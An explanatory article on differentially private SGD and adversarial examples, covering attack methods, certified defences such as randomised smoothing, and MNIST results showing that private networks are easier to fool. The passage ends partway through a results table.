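# Adversarial vulnerability of neural networks trained with differentially private SGD

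## What are DP-SGD and adversarial examples?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method of training neural networks that limits how much the trained network can depend on any single training example. It is meant to protect the privacy of the people whose records are in the training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. For instance, a network might label a photograph of a cat as a bus after changes to its pixels that are too faint to notice.

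For years, researchers mostly studied DP-SGD and adversarial examples separately. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) reported that networks trained with DP-SGD can be easier to fool than ordinary ones. Researchers have since disagreed about when and why this happens.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, not of a network. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random batches, added noise), so a procedure $\mathcal{A}$ run on a dataset $D$ yields a distribution over possible networks. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

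$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Differential privacy means that training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same network if any one person's record had been missing. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, where ε is called the privacy budget. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, so a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee.

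The extra term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) recommends setting δ well below 1/n for a dataset of n records, because in the worst case each record would have probability δ of being fully exposed. An attacker could then expect to identify δn people, and that number should be far below one.

The definition also limits what a snooper can learn. Suppose someone holds the trained weights and tries to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, restate the definition as a pair of constraints on that person's false positive rate and false negative rate:

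$$P_{\mathrm{FP}}+e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{FN}}\ge 1-\delta,\qquad e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{FP}}+P_{\mathrm{FN}}\ge 1-\delta .$$

If ε = 1 and we ignore δ, an attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time must miss at least 86% of the training-set members. At ε = 8, which is within the range of ε ≤ 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues describe as usual in deep learning, the same calculation rules out almost nothing. But ε is an upper bound on leakage, and the attacks tried so far have revealed less than it allows.

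Private training usually reduces accuracy. The best private network that Ponomareva and colleagues cited in 2023 for ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data. The same architecture reached 76.8% when trained without privacy.

### One step of DP-SGD

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, averages the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

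Standard SGD does not limit the influence of one example, because a single gradient can be arbitrarily large. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) adapted earlier private versions of SGD to deep networks. One step of its algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch, including each training example with probability q.
2. For each example i in the batch, compute its own gradient $g_i=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i,y_i)$.
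3. Clip it: replace $g_i$ with $\bar g_i = g_i/\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)$. A gradient longer than the clipping norm C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in each coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size B to get $\tilde g$.
6. Update the weights: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\tilde g$, where η is the learning rate.

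Suppose a network has two weights and a batch contains two examples, with gradients (3, 4) and (−0.5, 0). Let the clipping threshold C be 1. The first gradient has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it stays unchanged. DP-SGD sums the clipped gradients to get (0.1, 0.8), whereas ordinary SGD would sum the originals to get (2.5, 4).

The clipped sum is shorter than the original and points in a different direction, about 83° above the first axis instead of 58°. Along that axis, the small gradient cancels a sixth of the large one before clipping (0.5 out of 3) and five sixths after it (0.5 out of 0.6). Clipping can bias training because this kind of distortion, unlike noise, may not average out over many steps.

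To finish the step, let σ = 1 and suppose the random draw is (0.3, −0.5). The noisy sum is (0.4, 0.3), half of that is (0.2, 0.15), and with η = 0.1 the two weights change by −0.02 and −0.015. The noise here is similar in size to the clipped sum because the batch is tiny. DP-SGD users favour large batches because the clipped sum can grow with the number of examples while the scale of the noise stays the same.

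The noise per weight can be small in real settings, but it adds up across the network. In their main experiments on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Tursynbek and colleagues used σ = 1.3, C = 1 and batches of 256, so the noise on the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.005 in each coordinate. With 100,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1.6, while the average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than 1.

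Clipping is also common in ordinary training, where it is usually enough to clip the averaged gradient. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before summing. This ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most the clipping threshold C, so noise proportional to C can mask the difference.

### Which settings determine ε

Each step reveals a little about the training data, and a routine called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss across steps. Ponomareva and colleagues list three settings that affect the final ε for a given δ under standard sampling assumptions: the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. When T is much smaller than (σ/q)², ε is roughly proportional to $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, so doubling the noise multiplier roughly halves ε, and quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles it.

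The privacy guarantee does not depend on the clipping norm C. One example can change the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio between them is at most 1/σ whatever C is. The guarantee does not depend on the learning rate either, because the learning rate scales the gradient after the noise is added. Any later computation preserves differential privacy if it does not use the data again.

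Two networks can therefore have the same ε but come from very different training runs. The effects of C and η also depend on each other. Halving C and doubling η leaves the update, including its noise, unchanged if every gradient in the batch is clipped both before and after the change.

A published ε also depends on the accounting method. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. For the same training run, ε is about 9.34 under the best general theorem then available and about 1.26 under their moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound.

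The standard calculation of ε assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random, but many implementations shuffle the dataset and cut it into fixed batches. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that many papers train with shuffling but report the ε for random sampling, an inaccuracy they trace back to the experiments of Abadi and colleagues. Small differences in reported ε between papers therefore mean little.

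### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

From here on, the attacker alters an input to a trained network with fixed weights and leaves the training data alone. Most attacks use gradients of the loss with respect to the *input*, which show how the loss would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. These differ from the gradients that DP-SGD clips and adds noise to during training, which are taken with respect to the *weights*.

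Let x be an input that the network correctly classifies as class y. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for x as a valid input x′ that lies within a fixed distance γ of x, called the attack radius, and that the network assigns to a class other than y. An image is valid if every pixel stays in its permitted range, usually 0 to 1.

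Two ways of measuring distance dominate. For a change Δ = x′ − x, they are

$$\|\Delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \Delta_j^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\Delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\Delta_j| .$$

A perturbation radius can be interpreted only if the norm is known. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing all of them by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both norms.

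The symbol ε usually means the attack radius in papers on adversarial examples and the privacy budget in papers on privacy. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) uses it for both, and Tursynbek and colleagues separate the two only by typeface. Here, ε is always the privacy budget and γ is the attack radius. C is the clipping norm, which some authors write as R, and σ is the noise multiplier alone, although some authors quote a noise level that already includes C.

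*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can matter. Suppose a score is the weighted sum w·x over n pixels, and an attacker moves every pixel by γ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The score rises by γmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, the score rises by about 78m, even though no pixel moves by more than 0.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

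### Attacks that raise the loss

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this idea to a neural network by treating it as linear near x:

$$x'=x+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient of the loss. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make an MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at an L∞ radius of 0.25. But FGSM is a weak test by design. Carlini and Wagner stressed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it is meant to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

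Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. If γ = 0.1 and a pixel starts at 0.5, three steps of 0.04 in the same direction would take it to 0.62, so the projection returns it to 0.60. The attack computes the gradient of the loss again at each step. For an L2 radius, it steps along the gradient itself rather than its signs.

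Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only loss gradients would do much better than PGD.

In practice, PGD was less reliable than hoped, and Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses. The first is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result but has to be guessed by the tester. The second is the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is nearly zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

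Croce and Hein showed this on a published network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the network's gradients was zero. When they divided all its logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, PGD became far more effective. This is a case of gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

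Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its own step size. It starts at 2γ, so that the search can cross the whole permitted region, and reviews progress at set checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved and the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint. APGD can also maximise a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

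$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where the z are the logits and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third largest of them. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the scale of a network's scores cannot hide the gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. They are APGD on the cross-entropy loss; APGD on a version of the DLR loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, a gradient-based search for small changes; and Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower.

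### Attacks that shrink the change

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed radius. It searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-k\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class i, t is the wrong class the attacker is aiming for, and k sets how clearly class t has to win. The left-hand term keeps the change small and the right-hand term pushes the input into class t. A binary search finds the constant c that balances them. What the attack needs is the gradient of the logits. It does not go through the cross-entropy loss, so it escapes the vanishing that occurs when $p_y$ is close to 1, though Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling of the logits could still defeat it.

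The Boundary Attack dispenses with gradients altogether. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed it for an attacker who can submit inputs and read off the predicted class, and nothing more. It begins far from x, with an image of random pixels, redrawn until the network's prediction is wrong. After that it repeats one cycle:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the same distance from x.
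2. If the image is still misclassified, take a small step towards x.
3. Keep the new image if it is misclassified, and otherwise go back to the old one.

The image thus moves along the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes, while getting closer to x. The attack shortens its sideways steps when far fewer than half of them stay on the wrong side of the boundary. It stops when the steps towards x have shrunk to effectively zero.

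The Boundary Attack needs many queries. Boenisch and colleagues ran it for 25,000 iterations on private networks. Still, it loses surprisingly little strength compared with CW, which has full access to the network. On the CIFAR-10 network that Brendel and colleagues tested, the median squared change per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the Boundary Attack and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for CW, where a smaller change means a stronger attack. On MNIST, CW made the smaller change.

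An attacker may not need to query the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one network, with any method, and uses them on another. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so problems with those gradients don't affect it.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. This measurement is an upper bound on the true share at that radius, because an input counts as robust when the attack fails, even though a better attack might have succeeded.

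The attack success rate is the share of *initially correct* inputs that the attack turns into errors. Its denominator differs from that of robust accuracy, so the two rates don't necessarily add up to 100%. Boenisch and colleagues, for instance, measured it on 1,000 test images that the network under attack had classified correctly.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two networks differently when their clean accuracies differ, as those of private and non-private networks usually do. For example, a non-private network might have 99% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy, and a private one 96% and 78%. The non-private network is more robust by robust accuracy. But out of every 100 test examples, the attack succeeds on 19 of the 99 that the non-private network classified correctly (19.2%) and 18 of the private network's 96 (18.8%), so the private network is more robust by attack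 success rate.

Minimum perturbation avoids choosing a radius. It is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently, which is the same as the distance to the decision boundary, and researchers report its mean or median over many inputs. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. CW and the Boundary Attack give upper bounds, since each returns an actual adversarial example and a nearer one may exist. DeepFool, another attack, estimates the distance by treating the network as linear around x. For the L2 norm and a wrong class k, the estimate is

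$$\frac{|f_y(x)-f_k(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_k(x)\|_2},$$

the gap between the two logits divided by how fast that gap can close, and the smallest value over all wrong classes is the estimated distance to the boundary. If the gap is 2 and it can close at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, the boundary should be about 0.5 away. A single estimate of this kind can err in either direction, because a curved boundary may lie nearer or farther than the straight-line approximation puts it.

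## Does a differential privacy guarantee protect against adversarial inputs?

A differential privacy guarantee does not protect against adversarial inputs. It limits the effect of changing a training example, but not how much a network's prediction can change when someone alters a test input.

Differential privacy requires that a small change to the training dataset has only a small effect on the trained weights, while robustness requires that a small change to an image has only a small effect on its predicted class. The two properties are easy to confuse because both limit how much a change to an input can affect an output.

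Predictions do inherit a form of stability from private training. Any later computation preserves differential privacy, so for every test input x and every class c,

$$\Pr[f_{\mathcal{A}(D)}(x)=c]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f_{\mathcal{A}(D')}(x)=c]+\delta ,$$

where $f_{\mathcal{A}(D)}$ is the network that results from training on D. Suppose a hospital trains a network on patients' scans with ε = 0.1. If it had left out one patient, the probability that training produces a network that labels a particular new scan "tumour" would differ by a factor of at most about 1.1, ignoring δ. But the same scan x appears on both sides of the inequality. Ruling out adversarial examples would require a comparison between x and an altered scan x′ on the same network, and the definition contains no such comparison.

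### Two procedures with ε = 0

A short proof shows that even the strictest privacy guarantee implies nothing about robustness. Consider two training procedures that never look at the data:

1. The first always returns a classifier that labels every input "cat".
2. The second returns a neural network with randomly drawn weights.

A training procedure that always returns the same constant classifier and one that returns a random network both satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, because the distribution over outcomes of each procedure is the same for every dataset. No attacker can change the constant classifier's answer at any attack radius, but the random network has adversarial examples.

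Several theorems support the claim about random networks when the network has a single output whose sign decides between two classes. Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step along the gradient is usually enough to flip the sign. The step is roughly 1/√d times the L2 length of the input, where d is the number of input coordinates. Their proof excludes networks whose width is exponential in d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that restriction.

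Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. One of his theorems covers networks with activation functions such as tanh and a fully connected first layer. With probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, such a network either outputs exactly zero or has an adversarial example at a distance of at most $\tau/\sqrt{d-2}$ times the input's length. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528, so setting τ = 13 gives a probability of about 99% and a distance of about 3.4% of the photograph's length. For an MNIST image, with d = 784, the same calculation gives 46%, which is not a small change. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance, so a nearer adversarial example may exist.

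The argument also works for networks accurate enough to be useful. Suppose a company downloads a network that someone else trained on public photographs, and releases it without using its customers' private photographs. The release satisfies ε = 0 with respect to the customers' data. The network is probably easy to fool if its makers trained it in the ordinary way, and probably much harder to fool if they used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The privacy guarantee is the same in both cases. A procedure that satisfies ε = 0 also satisfies every larger ε, so no privacy budget rules out either network.

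Robustness doesn't imply privacy either. A training procedure could read the first training record and return a classifier that always outputs that record's label. No adversarial change to the input can alter the output, but the output reveals the label to everyone who uses the classifier.

### PixelDP

Some of the confusion comes from a defence that uses the mathematics of differential privacy against adversarial examples. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating a test image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network for each prediction. This makes the class scores random, and a small change to the pixels only slightly changes the distribution of those scores.

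PixelDP has its own versions of ε and δ, written here as β and ρ because they have nothing to do with the privacy of the training data. Let A(x) be the random vector of class scores, each between 0 and 1. PixelDP requires that for any two images x and x′ within the attack radius γ of each other, and any set S of possible scores,

$$\Pr[A(x)\in S]\le e^{\beta}\Pr[A(x')\in S]+\rho .$$

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\rho)}\,\Delta\gamma/\beta$ is enough when β ≤ 1. Here Δ is the largest factor by which the layers before the noise can multiply the L2 norm of a change to the image, and it equals 1 if the noise is added directly to the pixels.

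The network predicts the class with the highest average score over the noise. An attacker who stays within the radius can push the average score of the winning class k down to no less than $(\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]-\rho)/e^{\beta}$. The attacker can raise the score of another class i to no more than $e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+\rho$. The prediction cannot change if the lowest possible score for k is above the highest possible score for every other class. Rearranging gives PixelDP's robustness condition:

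$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]\;>\;e^{2\beta}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\beta})\rho .$$

Lecuyer and colleagues used β = 1 and ρ = 0.05 in their main experiments. At those values, the winning score must exceed about 7.4 times the runner-up's score plus 0.19. If an image passes this test, no attack within the radius, known or unknown, can change its prediction. This guarantee is called a certificate of robustness.

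The average scores have to be estimated from repeated noisy predictions, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 noise draws to certify a CIFAR-10 image, which took 42 times as long as one prediction. On ImageNet, a network they built for L2 changes of up to 0.1 had 68.3% clean accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the undefended network. The defended network classified 59% of test images correctly with a certificate covering L2 changes smaller than 0.09.

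Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) stated the connection in general terms in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*. They measured the difference between two output distributions with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the one behind ordinary differential privacy. When the inputs and outputs are left unspecified, a private procedure and a robust randomised classifier satisfy the same definition. This equivalence is correct, but the robustness covers only the kind of input that the privacy covers. DP-SGD is private with respect to training records, so it is robust to changes in those records. For the equivalence to give robustness to changes in pixels, the procedure would have to be private with respect to pixels.

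### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a much better certificate for the same basic idea, with a proof that does not use differential privacy. Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel, applies f to many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. (Cohen and colleagues write σ for s.)

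Let $p_A$ be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The prediction of g cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius. Since $p_B$ can be at most $1-p_A$, a simpler and more cautious version is $R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

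For example, suppose s = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change to the image with an L2 length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed prediction. PixelDP's analysis gives a radius of only about 0.195 for the same numbers.

The formula comes from finding the most vulnerable base classifier that answers "cat" 90% of the time around x. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length r then lowers the probability of "cat" from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/s)$, which stays above one half as long as r is less than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because such a worst case exists, nobody can certify a larger L2 radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

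The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With s = 0.5 and a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the noise vector has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius in the example. The base classifier has to classify these noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Their best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of test images and had 67% accuracy on unaltered images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

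### Noise at prediction time does not protect the training data

PixelDP and randomised smoothing certify predictions but do not make the training data private. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every training image and gives a new image the label of the closest one. Smoothing would give this classifier certified predictions, but anyone who obtained it would also obtain all the training images.

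The same reasoning applies to a neural network, although it stores its training data less openly. Smoothing adds noise to the test input after training, so it doesn't change the weights or any information they contain about the training data.

PixelDP also uses noise during training, because Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy was close to zero without it. But PixelDP does not clip each example's gradient, so one record can have a large effect on the weights. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training method does not guarantee privacy for the training data, and that private training does not necessarily produce a network with PixelDP's robustness.

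A network trained with DP-SGD normally gives the same scores each time for the same image, so PixelDP's argument, which relies on randomness in the scores, does not apply. Its owner could still use randomised smoothing, as with any other network, but the privacy guarantee does not determine the size of the certified radius. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) aims for both privacy and certified robustness, so it includes a separate robustness check for each prediction.

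### What private training does bound

Private training does protect against one kind of attack, called data poisoning, in which an attacker changes some of the training examples to influence the resulting network. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on how well this can work against private training.

Suppose the attacker wants to minimise a non-negative cost, such as the squared distance between the trained weights and some weights the attacker would prefer. Let J(D) be the average cost over the randomness of training on the clean data, and J(D̃) the average cost after the attacker has changed k examples. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then

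$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\;e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D).$$

The proof works by changing the examples one at a time. Each change can reduce the average cost by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so k changes can reduce it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.1, an attacker has to change at least seven examples to halve the cost. At ε = 8, the bound offers practically no protection, because it allows changing a single example to reduce the cost by a factor of almost 3,000.

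The guarantee is weaker for DP-SGD because it has δ > 0. In this case, Ma and colleagues had to assume that the cost has a maximum, and their bound no longer rules out an attacker reducing the cost to zero by changing enough examples. Their attacks on two simpler private training methods achieved less than the theory allows, which may mean that the real protection is stronger or that better attacks exist.

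A poisoning attacker has to act before training, without knowing what random noise the training procedure will draw. An attacker looking for an adversarial example can wait for the finished network, compute its gradients, and try as many changes to the input as they like. This attacker changes k = 0 training examples, so the bound guarantees only that an unchanged dataset yields the usual distribution of networks, some or all of which may be easy to fool.

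### Why the effect has to be measured or derived

DP-SGD may still make a network more or less robust, because clipping and noise affect the weights that training produces. But the value of ε does not determine this effect. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports that the clipping norm and the learning rate, which do not change ε, significantly affect robustness.

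One way to find the effect is to train networks and attack them, as Tursynbek and colleagues did after noting that the influence of DP-SGD on robustness was unclear. Another is to analyse the training process mathematically. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) does this for small networks trained with DP-SGD. It derives a bound on the adversarial test loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_p\le\gamma}L(\theta,x+\Delta,y)\Big],$$

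which is the average, over test inputs, of the highest loss an attacker can cause within the radius γ. The analysis suggests that the noise added for privacy can make a network more vulnerable. That conclusion depends on conditions specific to the paper's setting, in addition to the fact that training is private.

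## Are networks trained with DP-SGD easier to fool?

In most direct comparisons, networks trained with DP-SGD are easier to fool than ordinary networks of the same design, and their lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. But these comparisons mostly use small networks and small images, and some private networks were harder to fool at some attack radii.

### FGSM and PGD on MNIST

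In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST with SGD and with DP-SGD, then attacked both versions. The network was a LeNet, a small design with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the 60,000 training images. The private version used σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

Without an attack, the non-private network classified 99.14% of test images correctly and the private one 96.53%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Under FGSM attacks, the gap was wider at every radius tested, reaching 15.4 points at an L∞ radius of 0.12.

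PGD, the stronger test, gave these robust accuracies:

| L∞ radius γ | PGD steps | Non-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 80.63% | 61.10% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 80.44% | 60.89% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 15.84% | 7.88% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10.15% | 4.36% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3.06% | 1.38% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 1.00% | 0.23% |

The results at radius 0.1 are the most informative. Ten extra steps lowered each network's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so a longer run of the same attack would probably change little. At radius 0.2, ten extra steps removed more than a third of the non-private network's remaining accuracy and almost half of the private network's, so both accuracies were still falling. At radius 0.3, the gap of 0.77 points after 40 steps is smaller than the gap without an attack, but only because both networks' accuracy is close to zero.

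Tursynbek and colleagues also counted how many PGD steps it took to cause an error. The private network generally needed fewer.

### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

The private network is less accurate even without an attack, so part of its deficit under attack comes from images it would have misclassified anyway. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes that part. If the attack doesn't correct any errors, the result, called retained accuracy here, is the share of initially correct images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, or 100% minus the attack success rate.

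Under a 40-step PGD attack at radius 0.1, the non-private network's accuracy fell from 99.14% to 80.44%, and the private network's fell from 96.53% to 60.89%. PGD therefore fooled the non-private network on about 19% of the images it had classified correctly, and the private network on about 37%, almost twice the share.

If the private network had retained 81% of its clean accuracy, as the non-private network did, its robust accuracy would have been 78.3%, 2.1 points below the non-private network's. The other 17.4 points of the 19.6-point gap are a loss of robustness.

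Retained accuracy is also biased, in favour of the private network. It excludes the images that a network misclassifies without an attack, which tend to be difficult ones and would probably have been easy to attack as well. The private network makes more of these errors, so its remaining images are probably harder to attack on average, and its true loss of robustness may be slightly larger than calculated. The bias should be small on MNIST, where the clean accuracies differ by only 2.6 points.

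The gap in clean accuracy between SGD and DP-SGD could be much larger on CIFAR-10. Tursynbek and colleagues trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and then trained only the fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 81.3% with SGD and 70.1% with DP-SGD at σ = 1 and C = 3. They judged this 11.2-point gap too large for an informative comparison under FGSM, PGD or image corruptions.

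For example, suppose an attack left both networks with 40% robust accuracy. They would be equally robust by that measure, but the private network would have retained 57% of its clean accuracy and the non-private one 49%. It would be unclear whether the private network was harder to fool or had already misclassified the difficult images before the attack. Attacking only the images that both networks classify correctly would be a fairer test. Tursynbek and colleagues instead estimated how far the images lie from the decision boundary and how curved the boundary is, which a later section covers.

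### Corrupted digits

Robustness can also mean coping with changes not designed to fool the network. MNIST-C applies 31 types of corruption to the MNIST test set, including blur, rotation and simulated fog. In the same study, accuracy averaged over all 31 types was 90.72% for the non-private network and 74.73% for the private one. Retained accuracy was about 92% and 77%, respectively.

The gap between the two networks was widest for three corruptions:

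| Corruption | Non-private | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 96.71% | 27.62% |
| Fog | 91.59% | 27.02% |
| Frost | 94.05% | 30.58% |

These three corruptions together account for about 40% of the average gap. Tursynbek and colleagues remark that the three look alike. All of them lighten the black background behind the digits, but the study doesn't establish why that should hurt a private network so badly.

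The median gap is much smaller, at 6.7 points, but still more than twice the gap on clean images. The private network trailed the non-private one by less than 2.6 points on only two corruptions, JPEG compression and pessimal noise. The private network is therefore weaker on most corruptions, though severely so on only a few.

These results do not depend on an attack algorithm, so they cannot be due to an attack working better on one network than on the other. But accuracy on foggy digits is weak evidence of how close the nearest adversarial example is, because an attacker picks the worst change within a small radius, while fog is a large change that isn't chosen to fool the network.

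### CW and the Boundary Attack on LeNet

Gradient masking can make both FGSM and PGD fail, so in 2021 Boenisch and colleagues added the CW attack and the gradient-free Boundary Attack.

Boenisch and colleagues trained two architectures on MNIST, a variant of LeNet and a custom convolutional network with larger filters. They trained each for 50 epochs with SGD or DP-SGD, using a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250. For each experiment, they randomly chose 1,000 test images that the network under attack had classified correctly. This keeps errors on clean images out of the results, but different networks were tested on different images. They do not report accuracy on clean images, so the reader cannot tell how strongly this selection favours the less accurate networks.

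PGD fooled the non-private LeNet less often than any of the private ones. The results of the other two attacks are below. A shorter CW distance or a higher Boundary Attack success rate means the network is more vulnerable.

| LeNet training | CW distance (L2) | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 1 | Boundary Attack success, L2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.21 | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 75.7% |
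| σ = 2, C = 1 | 1.04 | 36.3% | 76.7% |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 76.3% |
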